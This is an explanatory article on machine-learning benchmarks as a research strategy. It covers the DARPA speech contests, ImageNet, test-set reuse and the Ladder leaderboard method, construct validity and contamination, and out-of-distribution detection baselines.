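# Safety benchmarks in machine learning as a research strategy

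## What a safety benchmark is and how a score can direct research

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A benchmark is a shared test for such programs. Everyone runs their system on the same problems, scores the answers by the same rule and publishes the result. Researchers first used benchmarks to track ordinary skills, such as reading handwriting or transcribing speech. More recently, researchers who worry about harm from AI have built benchmarks to measure how safe a system is. They also hope these benchmarks will draw other researchers to safety, because people in machine learning tend to work on problems that have a score.

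### The parts of a benchmark

Later papers often take their definition of a benchmark from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). It defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that together represent a task, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a common way to compare methods. The task is the problem to solve, the dataset supplies particular cases of it, and the metric turns a system's outputs into a single number. A test that nobody else uses is not yet a benchmark in this sense, however carefully its author made it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adds a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of systems by score.

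MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has all of these parts. The task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9. The dataset pairs each image with the correct digit, the metric is accuracy (the share of digits a system names correctly), and a public leaderboard still tracks results.

The builder of such a test divides the images into a training set, from which a system learns, and a test set, used only for scoring. A program that stored every training image and its label would score 100% on those images but might fail on the next 7 that somebody wrote. A system's score on unfamiliar images shows whether it can read digits. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

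In symbols, the error of a system f on n test examples is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for the system's output. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, nine mistakes on 100 images give an error of 0.09. What one really wants to know is the average error over all the images that the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make the test error a good estimate of that average: the system must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be independent draws from the same source, and there must be enough of them.

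People often break the independence condition, usually in good faith. In a teaching example from the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a student has 1,000 items and uses 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method scores 68% on the test items and the student's own method scores 64%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps trying, and reports the 77% reached after eight experiments. With only 100 test items, luck alone typically moves a score like this by about five points either way. If eight versions were all truly 65% accurate and made independent errors, their best score would average about 72%. Much of the improvement could therefore be chance, and the existing method was tested only once. The standard remedy is to try out settings on a third portion of the data, the validation set. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) calls for a fixed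 split into training, validation and test sets that do not overlap.

### From a score to a field of research

Suppose someone wants vision systems that cope with bad weather. That goal is too vague to give a researcher much to work on, because nobody could say whether a given paper had advanced it. If that person adds artificial fog and snow to several thousand photographs and counts how many a system still labels correctly, a doctoral student can start work, even though artificial fog is only a small part of bad weather. *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, treats turning a nebulous idea into a metric as the hardest part of designing a benchmark, harder than collecting the data.

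The score lets researchers see small gains, which matters because most research ideas help only a little. The guide recommends having enough test examples to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which in practice means at least a few thousand. It also recommends that scores start low, because researchers who see 90% will assume there is little left to do. Researchers can publish a gain once they can measure it. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who use benchmarks, or have decided against using them, in research, product development and policy. The leader of an AI research team said that an academic paper that does not beat the benchmark "won't get published". A doctoral student described the academic goal as "to just push the number higher".

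A common test also lets groups that have never met compare methods. Each can report a score, and a third group can see which method did better without having to take either group's word for it. In the same interviews, the doctoral student said that with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". Another student said that a public dataset draws technical people to a problem. They can download the data and start work without access to a hospital or a fleet of cars.

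Cash prizes can accelerate and redirect research. *Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2022) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, which did this for systems that recommend films and products. Companies also have a reason to compete, because a high place on a leaderboard goes together with commercial adoption, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes. Once papers report scores on a benchmark, later papers have results to compare against, and reviewers come to expect the comparison. Bommasani adds that this inertia can keep a benchmark in use after researchers have found serious faults in it.

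Bommasani's central claim is that a benchmark gets its power to direct research from adoption, and he observes that most builders never say how adoption will come about. He also thought in 2022 that evaluation was losing influence over language models, the programs that generate text. Only one dataset was used in more than half of 32 papers that introduced such models, and he concluded that money and computing power influenced the work far more than any test did. The Center for AI Safety argues that a benchmark's qualities multiply rather than add, so a single weakness, such as software that is hard to use, can leave an otherwise good test with no users.

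The evidence that scores direct research in this way comes mostly from testimony and hindsight. Bommasani concedes that it is hard to know what researchers would have done if a famous benchmark had never existed.

### Robustness, anomaly detection and hazardous capability

One kind of safety benchmark, the robustness benchmark, measures how well a system works when its inputs are corrupted, unusual or chosen by an attacker. One item might be a photograph of a school bus with artificial snow added. The correct answer is still "school bus", and the score is the system's accuracy over many such altered images.

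Anomaly detection concerns inputs for which a system has no right answer. If a digit reader trained on MNIST is shown a handwritten letter K, for example, all ten of its possible answers are wrong. A good system would flag the image as unlike anything it was trained on so that a person could step in. Systems score better when they rate letters as more anomalous than digits. Researchers call this version out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because the letters come from a different source than the training data.

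A hazardous-capability benchmark tests for knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, so a high score is a warning. An item might be a multiple-choice question about why a laboratory step in growing a dangerous virus failed, with four explanations from which an experienced virologist could pick the right one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older language model GPT-2. GPT-5 knows far more and writes more coherently, but it could reasonably be judged less safe because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

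Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for known risks using triggers fixed in advance, such as a set list of prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. These tests rarely cover well-documented failures from older research, such as trouble with unfamiliar data. Robustness and anomaly detection have therefore been research topics for longer than they have been part of what is now usually called safety evaluation.

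### Target and instrument

A researcher may use a benchmark as a target to improve on, while a company or a regulator may use the same test to inform a decision about a particular system. Bommasani makes nearly the same distinction when he describes evaluation as a force that changes what a field does and as a lens for studying models. Evaluation succeeds as a force if research moves in the desired direction, and as a lens if people come to understand the models correctly.

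A benchmark used as a research target often only needs to put methods in the right order. If method B beats method A both on the test and elsewhere, researchers who follow the score will move in the right direction, even if neither percentage means much outside the test. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that rankings on ImageNet, the photograph benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, carried over well to other datasets, while the accuracy figures did not. He does not claim the same for tests that pool many tasks to rank language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

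Decisions usually require more than a ranking of systems. Someone deciding whether to release a system wants to know how often it will fail in use, and how badly. The best of five systems may still be unfit for a hospital. A research scientist in policy told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks meant to inform policy require an understanding of "absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". The interviewers also found that in product work, a low score could stop a release but a high score did not guarantee one.

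Design choices that suit one use of a benchmark often make it worse for the other. The Center for AI Safety advises builders to remove the parts that current systems already solve and to average everything into one figure. This is sensible for attracting researchers, but the score then no longer reflects ordinary use, and the average can hide a serious weakness in one category. Separate scores can also mislead. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the language model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its requests for hateful or toxic content, a gap of under three points. They then multiplied the share that the model did not refuse by how often people make each kind of request in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hateful content. Neither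 figure accounts for how severe the harm would be, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review distinguish levels of severity.

A benchmark can measure a system well and still be a poor target for research. The Center for AI Safety advises benchmark builders against using human graders, because they are expensive and discourage researchers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues for tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, because such tasks are less likely to leak, but an outside student can do very little with a test like that. The conflict is sharper for tests of hazardous knowledge, since a leaderboard that rewarded the highest score on virus troubleshooting would encourage people to make systems more dangerous. A test that every system passes leaves researchers nothing to improve, but an engineer may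 still want to run it, because a sudden drop in the score would show that an update had broken something.

### What can go wrong with a score

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audits of British universities. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, if a company rewards its engineers for the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses, they can raise that share by making it refuse harmless requests too. Anyone who builds a benchmark to attract researchers is deliberately turning a measure into a target, so the law applies to the whole strategy.

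Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test for social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark when they release a commercial model. The same study found that safety tests said to measure the same thing often agree only weakly. The tests may still be good, since a word like "bias" may cover several distinct properties, but one test cannot stand in for the rest. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity.

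Contamination occurs when test examples, or close copies of them, get into a system's training data. This can happen by accident when a developer collects training text from the open internet. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code, is a clear example. OpenAI found that all three models it probed, including one of its own, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

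Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without improving the property it is meant to measure. For example, a team might train its vision system on the same snow effect that a robustness test uses, and gain many points even though the system handles real snow no better than before. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses the word for any strategic action meant to raise a model's leaderboard rank, including deliberately training on the test data.

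A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. The best methods on MNIST reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, so a difference of one or two mistakes is almost no evidence of which method reads digits better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal index of saturation.

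A benchmark's ceiling is not always clear. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit in which about 30% of the tasks were judged to be broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least roughly ten points of that top score came from broken ones. OpenAI, which uses such results in safety and release decisions, withdrew its recommendation.

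## From 1980s speech contests to ImageNet: how benchmarks came to drive machine learning

Benchmarks became the usual way to judge machine learning research because a US government agency needed a reliable way to tell which of the AI work it funded was good. By the 1980s, it had paid for decades of this work without one, so it made researchers compete on a shared test.

### Speech contests and the Common Task Framework

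The agency was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, base their account on archives and 45 interviews. DARPA gave a small circle of AI researchers large grants with few conditions, starting with $2.2 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects. Some officials who managed the grants in the 1980s could not follow the technical work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they judged it partly by who looked nervous while presenting.

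Speech recognition had lost its funders well before then. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966. Three years later he published a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing the field to schemes for "turning water into gasoline". He complained that it raised money through glamour and deceit and produced little reliable knowledge. Funders largely stayed away until 1986, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975.

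In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech, proposed a contest. DARPA would choose the task, and researchers would build systems to transcribe recordings they had never heard. The score would be the share of words a system got right. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, but every competitor would have to share its methods. DARPA called this the Common Task Framework. *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) instead credits the idea to Charles Wayne, another programme manager, who ran the first contest in 1987. Wayne brought in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, to prepare the shared data. Grantees took the test twice a year.

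The 1987 contest had two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on handwritten rules about language. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words are most likely to have produced a given sound. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical method won clearly. According to Koch and Peterson, linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Counting correct words is a crude way to score a transcript, since a system loses as much for missing "the" as for missing a name, but the results settled the dispute after years of argument.

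Researchers disliked the tests, which one compared to being back in first grade, but they took part because money was scarce. Kenneth Church, a language researcher quoted by Barocas and colleagues, recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year soon "began to evaluate themselves every hour". He adds that DARPA could keep paying for the work because it could now plot progress over time.

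Bill Highleyman had already set out many of the same principles for shared tests in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition, and he mailed his data to other researchers, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note. DARPA added the money and authority to make a whole field follow those principles.

### TIMIT, UCI and ImageNet

The DARPA speech programme also paid for one of the oldest benchmark datasets, TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and MIT. The first version came out on a CD-ROM in December 1988. It contains about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and was already divided into training and test data, as later benchmarks are. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments. Barocas and colleagues report that 70% of the speakers were men and 92% were white, and that early speech recognition systems performed unevenly across demographic groups. A team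 could improve its TIMIT score without finding out how well its system recognised speech from groups that were poorly represented in the dataset.

Benchmarks also spread without a funder to enforce them. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online a collection of datasets that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Its most popular dataset has measurements of 150 iris flowers, and the task is to name the species. Researchers adopted the repository quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Using its datasets also protected them from the suspicion that they had invented data to suit their methods. That suspicion could arise with artificial data, such as the variations of the letters E and X on which Frank Rosenblatt had tested his perceptron, an early learning machine of the 1950s.

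The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, shows how a leaderboard can demonstrate the value of an existing method. Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of how its customers would rate films, and 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. The contest established the reputation of matrix factorisation, a method that describes every film and every viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations in 1998, but nobody had clearly shown that it beat the alternatives until the contest.

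A benchmark can also hide a difference between methods. In the 1990s, support vector machines, a statistical method with attractive mathematical guarantees, read digits about as well as neural networks did. Neural networks are programs made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust during training. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. Barocas and colleagues name such near-ties as one reason interest in neural networks faded in that decade. Researchers needed a larger and harder test to see how much better neural networks could be.

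ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. About 49,000 people in 167 countries checked the labels through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people to do small tasks. The annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. Because many photographs show more than one thing, the organisers allowed each system five guesses per photograph and counted an error only if none matched the official label.

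In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Earlier entries had improved by much smaller steps. Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet's design as nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, but far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Its builders could train it because they used graphics processors and had more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The competition's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that researchers adopted several now-standard techniques for training neural networks largely because those techniques raised ImageNet scores.

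### Why reusing a test set should have failed

All this progress relied on a practice that statisticians warned against. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advises readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, has 10,000 test images. Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, counts more than 15,000 papers that report results on it, and each paper may have involved many unreported attempts.

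Testing many systems on the same images does little harm if nobody sees a score before the systems are finished. Suppose that k systems are fixed in advance and there are n test examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the probability that at least one measured error is more than ε away from the true one:

Pr(some error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

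The exponential shrinks so quickly that a large k matters little. Solving for ε shows that the likely worst mistake scales as √((log k)/n). With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, all 1,000 measured errors are within about 2.3 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence.

This reasoning fails if researchers see each score before they build the next system. In the worst case, the mistake can then grow like √(k/n), which for the same numbers is √0.1, or roughly 30 points. At 10,000 attempts, a number CIFAR-10 passed long ago, the formula gives 100 points, so the theory no longer limits how large the mistake can be.

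Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces this growth without any machine learning. In a contest of yes-or-no questions with secret answers, a contestant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips and keeps the half or so that, by luck, score slightly above 50%. The contestant then answers each question with the majority vote of those lists, which combines their small advantages. With 10,000 questions, a normal approximation puts the final score at about 57%. The gain is smaller than the 30-point figure suggests because the formula leaves out a constant factor, but the contestant is still no better than chance at answering new questions. In a simulation, the attack steadily improved the score on the 4,000 labels behind a public leaderboard and did no better than chance on 8,000 others.

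Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score. Suppose the margin is one point and a contestant's best error is 30%. A submission with an error of 29.5% leaves the leaderboard at 30%, and the contestant learns only that it was not a clear improvement. An error of 28.3% changes the display to 28%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest point. The displayed error can fall at most 100 times on its way from 100% to 0%, so the leaderboard reveals very little about the secret answers, however many lists of coin flips somebody submits.

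Under the Ladder, the gap between the best score displayed and the best true score grows at most like ((log kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants again, that is about 12 points for 1,000 submissions to a test of 10,000 examples, and about 13 points for a million submissions. The guarantee is weak for a small contest but hardly gets worse as submissions increase. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. A contestant can still undermine the method by opening many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related method that puts an algorithm between the researcher and the test data. The number of safe uses then grows roughly as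 the square of the number of test examples.

Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The ranking barely changed. A few neighbouring entries in the top ten swapped places, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The ranking was stable partly because the contestants had not overfitted much, meaning that they scored about as well on unseen data as on the public test data. The experiment showed that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest, but not how often real contests need it.

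### What happened when researchers collected new photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether years of reuse had spoiled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by building their test sets again with new images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that its builders had used, and two of the researchers labelled them by the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check them. They then ran a decade's worth of published systems on the new images.

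Every system did worse. First-guess accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet system went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses, the best system still lost about six points, which had taken the field roughly five years to gain.

The order of the systems hardly changed. On ImageNet the new accuracy followed a straight line:

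new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old images. The line predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the actual score was 67.0%. Some systems with similar scores changed order. The system in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

The slope of the line is the main evidence against the statisticians' fear. If researchers had been fitting their systems to the particular test images, they would have had more chance to do so with later systems, whose gains would have shrunk on new photographs, giving a slope below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.69. Chance cannot explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point in either direction.

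Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Workers had looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked those that showed a given category, such as a breed of dog. The researchers built three versions of the new test set according to how often workers picked each photograph. In the version closest to the original ImageNet, workers had picked the average photograph 73% of the time, and accuracy was 11.8 points below the old scores. In the version with an average of 85%, accuracy was 3.2 points below the old scores, and in the version with an average of 93%, it was 2.1 points above. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same source. The researchers concede that reuse might still have caused every system to lose about the same number of points, since a uniform loss would not change the slope.

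They also offer a simple mathematical picture of why the order survived, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose each system j has a single level of skill, sⱼ, and the difficulty of the images varies around an average μ with variance σ². Then its accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If σ² is 1 and μ is 0, systems with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86%. If the images become harder and μ rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 76%. Both fall by ten points or more, but the better system stays ahead. The argument depends on the assumption that one number describes how good a system is.

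So much reuse may have done so little damage because researchers were following something like the Ladder without knowing it. They mostly build on a result only if it clearly beats the previous best. Another possible reason is that ordinary training produces rather similar systems, so researchers were searching through something less varied than random lists of answers. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to decide between these explanations. The number of classes may also help. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that an attacker can do less damage when a question has many possible answers. For 1,000 attempts and 10,000 test examples, their bound is about 10 points with 1,000 classes and 30 with two, ignoring constants and slow-growing factors.

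The new ImageNet photographs still resembled the old ones, and the systems had trained on the original data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the field would have made the same progress with a completely different benchmark. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but the classes were nouns that do not appear in ImageNet. A program selected the pictures from a huge collection of web images by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, so many were wrong. Another program, given a picture from either dataset, correctly identified which one it came from 97% of the time.

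They then took nine important designs, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on the new data. They fixed the amount of tuning in advance and gave every design the same amount, to avoid biasing the results toward the order they expected. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy ranged from about 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best design, and on ImageNot it ranged from about 40% to 60%. The best design was therefore about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the relative improvements on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

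Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark's main function should be to produce reliable rankings, and that ImageNet's careful labels may not have been necessary for this. Later theoretical work from Hardt's group, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, supports the point about labels. If annotators are unreliable, benchmark builders do better to label many examples once each than to label fewer examples several times. In an essay for the institute, Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rules and the results held up anyway.

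This agreement has limits. The nine designs were famous successes from a decade of research, and the gaps between many of them were wide. Salaudeen and Hardt note that an earlier comparison found less stable rankings on some older and smaller datasets. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored ImageNet systems with new labels. Among the less accurate half of the systems, each point gained on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, but the relationship was weaker among the best systems. Some of the best systems agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did, so an answer counted as wrong under the old labels could be better than the official one.

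### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Hardt's evidence concerns whether researchers picked the best of the systems they built, while Koch and Peterson examine what researchers stopped building. Using about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, they estimated how quickly research on five approaches to machine learning was growing. Work on neural networks took off in 2013, the year after AlexNet's win. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

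They argue that when a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest choice for a researcher's career is to take the current best method and improve it a little. From 2012 the surest way to do that was to use a larger network and more data, and a few technology companies had the most data and computers. Researchers lost interest in qualities that accuracy does not measure, such as whether anyone can explain a system's decisions or how many examples it needs. In machine learning papers, tables of final accuracy have largely replaced learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so make it easy to spot a method that learns from little data.

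The same history offers some evidence that benchmarks alone did not cause the field's monoculture. For about two decades after the first speech contest, researchers used benchmarks and still worked on a wide variety of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. The contest itself had opened speech research to a method that established experts looked down on. Koch and Peterson accept this, and their explanation also includes graphics processors, large datasets and corporate money. They decline to say whether the monoculture was better or worse for knowledge than the alternative, and they grant that it may have brought the field closer to general AI.

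Writing in 2026, Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same pressure. They repeat Hardt's phrase that benchmarking is the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that a new algorithm is judged largely by whether it beats the best previous score. They are less troubled by the result. They think the field's concentration on ImageNet was reasonable if gains there were also gains in recognising images generally. They find good support for that condition, as long as ImageNet is read as a ranking. Hardt's essay also accepts the complaint that benchmarks encourage narrow goals and stifle more creative work.

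These positions are compatible. ImageNot changed the pictures, labels and classes, but it kept accuracy as the measure and trained every design on about a million images. It is good evidence that another large photograph benchmark would have favoured the same designs, but it does not show which designs would have won if the field had spent the 2010s competing to learn from a hundred pictures, or to give reasons that a doctor could check.

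### What a safety benchmark can count on

The monoculture argument is partly encouraging for someone who wants to steer research toward safety. If researchers neglected some qualities because no popular score included them, a popular score for one of those qualities might get researchers to work on it again. Someone building a safety benchmark can copy most of what DARPA required, including a narrow task, hidden test data and published methods. UCI's success suggests that convenience can partly substitute for funding. But DARPA also paid the winners, and companies had commercial reasons to want better image recognition. A safety benchmark has no such incentives behind it unless somebody provides them. If it does become popular, researchers may settle on whichever method raises its score most easily.

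Heavy reuse may also be more harmful for a safety benchmark than it was for ImageNet. Many safety tests have only two possible answers, such as whether an input is anomalous or a request is harmful, so they lack the protection that 1,000 classes gave ImageNet. They may also be small. With 500 test items, the worst-case formula guarantees nothing after a few hundred attempts. Ordinary research may never come near the worst case, but a company that needs a good safety score has a reason to look for shortcuts, unlike most of the people who refined ImageNet systems.

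A stable ranking is little help to someone who needs to know how often a system will fail. The best system in the ImageNet replication misclassified 17.1% of the old photographs and 27.8% of the new ones. That is about 60% more errors, although nobody had altered the photographs or tried to fool the system. Accuracy also drops sharply on deliberately damaged images, such as those in ImageNet-C.

Progress on one kind of robustness also does not guarantee progress on another. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 system trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Its accuracy on the new photographs was almost exactly what the line for ordinary systems predicted, so the training had given it no extra protection against this change. This is only one system, but the result is a reason not to treat a robustness score as a measure of robustness in general.

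Even the stability of rankings depends on conditions that modern language models do not meet. The ImageNet systems mostly learned from the same training images, so a better score usually meant a better method. Language models learn from enormous collections of web text. Even if that text contains none of the test questions, an outsider cannot tell how much of it resembles the test. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares this to two students, one of whom has simply crammed better for the exam. He suggests training every model on the same practice material for the task before comparing them. This makes sense for finding the model with the most potential, but in a safety test it would not measure how the model behaves as its developer released it.

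The other change is that one model now performs many tasks, so a benchmark has to combine the results. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If the benchmark adds up each model's places and the lowest total wins, A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Then two weaker models join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. B's total is still 5, but A's rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

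If a benchmark averaged models' scores instead of their places, adding new models would not change the order of the existing ones. But a task on which scores range over 40 points would count for far more than one on which they range over two. Hardt reports that no solution is perfect, and that more varied tasks make the ranking more sensitive to changes that should not matter. A single level of skill no longer describes a model, because it can be good at one task and poor at another. A benchmark that combines refusing dangerous requests, resisting manipulation and avoiding social bias into one safety score has the same difficulty, and its ranking may depend on how the builder combined the scores.

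## Anomaly detection since 2016: a baseline that defined a research area

Research on anomaly detection in neural networks took off after *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) supplied a very simple method, a standard metric and a set of tests that anyone could run. This was much less than DARPA offered in its speech contests, where it paid people to take part. Hendrycks and Gimpel were concerned that classifiers often fail silently. A medical system, for example, may give a confident diagnosis for a case that it should have passed to a doctor.

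### The highest probability as a warning sign

A classifier computes one number z for each class. A formula called the softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier trained to recognize only cats, dogs and trucks gives a photograph scores of 5, 2 and 1 for those classes. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, with about 94% for "cat". If another photograph scores 2, 1.5 and 1, "cat" still ranks first, but with only about 51%. The 2016 baseline uses only the highest probability and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly. It needs no retraining and no examples of anomalies.

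Using this as an alarm requires choosing a threshold below which an input is flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided that choice by scoring detectors with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal input.

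For example, suppose the anomaly score is 1 minus the highest probability. Three normal images score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two anomalous images score 0.30 and 0.60. There are six ways to pair a normal image with an anomalous one. The anomaly at 0.60 scores higher than all three normal images, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. Many papers report these figures as percentages.

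AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which helps because the probabilities are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the baseline still reached an AUROC of 90% on that test.

### A line of papers

Hendrycks and Gimpel created anomalies by treating one existing dataset as normal and another as anomalous. The baseline reached 95% when a CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag photographs of scenes, and 85% when a digit reader had to flag printed characters. It did much worse when the two sources were similar, reaching only 61% when a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text had to flag words from blogs. They also showed that another method could beat the baseline on some tasks, and invited other researchers to do better.

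*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 baseline paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often used poor or proprietary data, and reusing public datasets made evaluation easier. Researchers could now try a new scoring rule on a classifier someone else had trained and compare the result with a published number.

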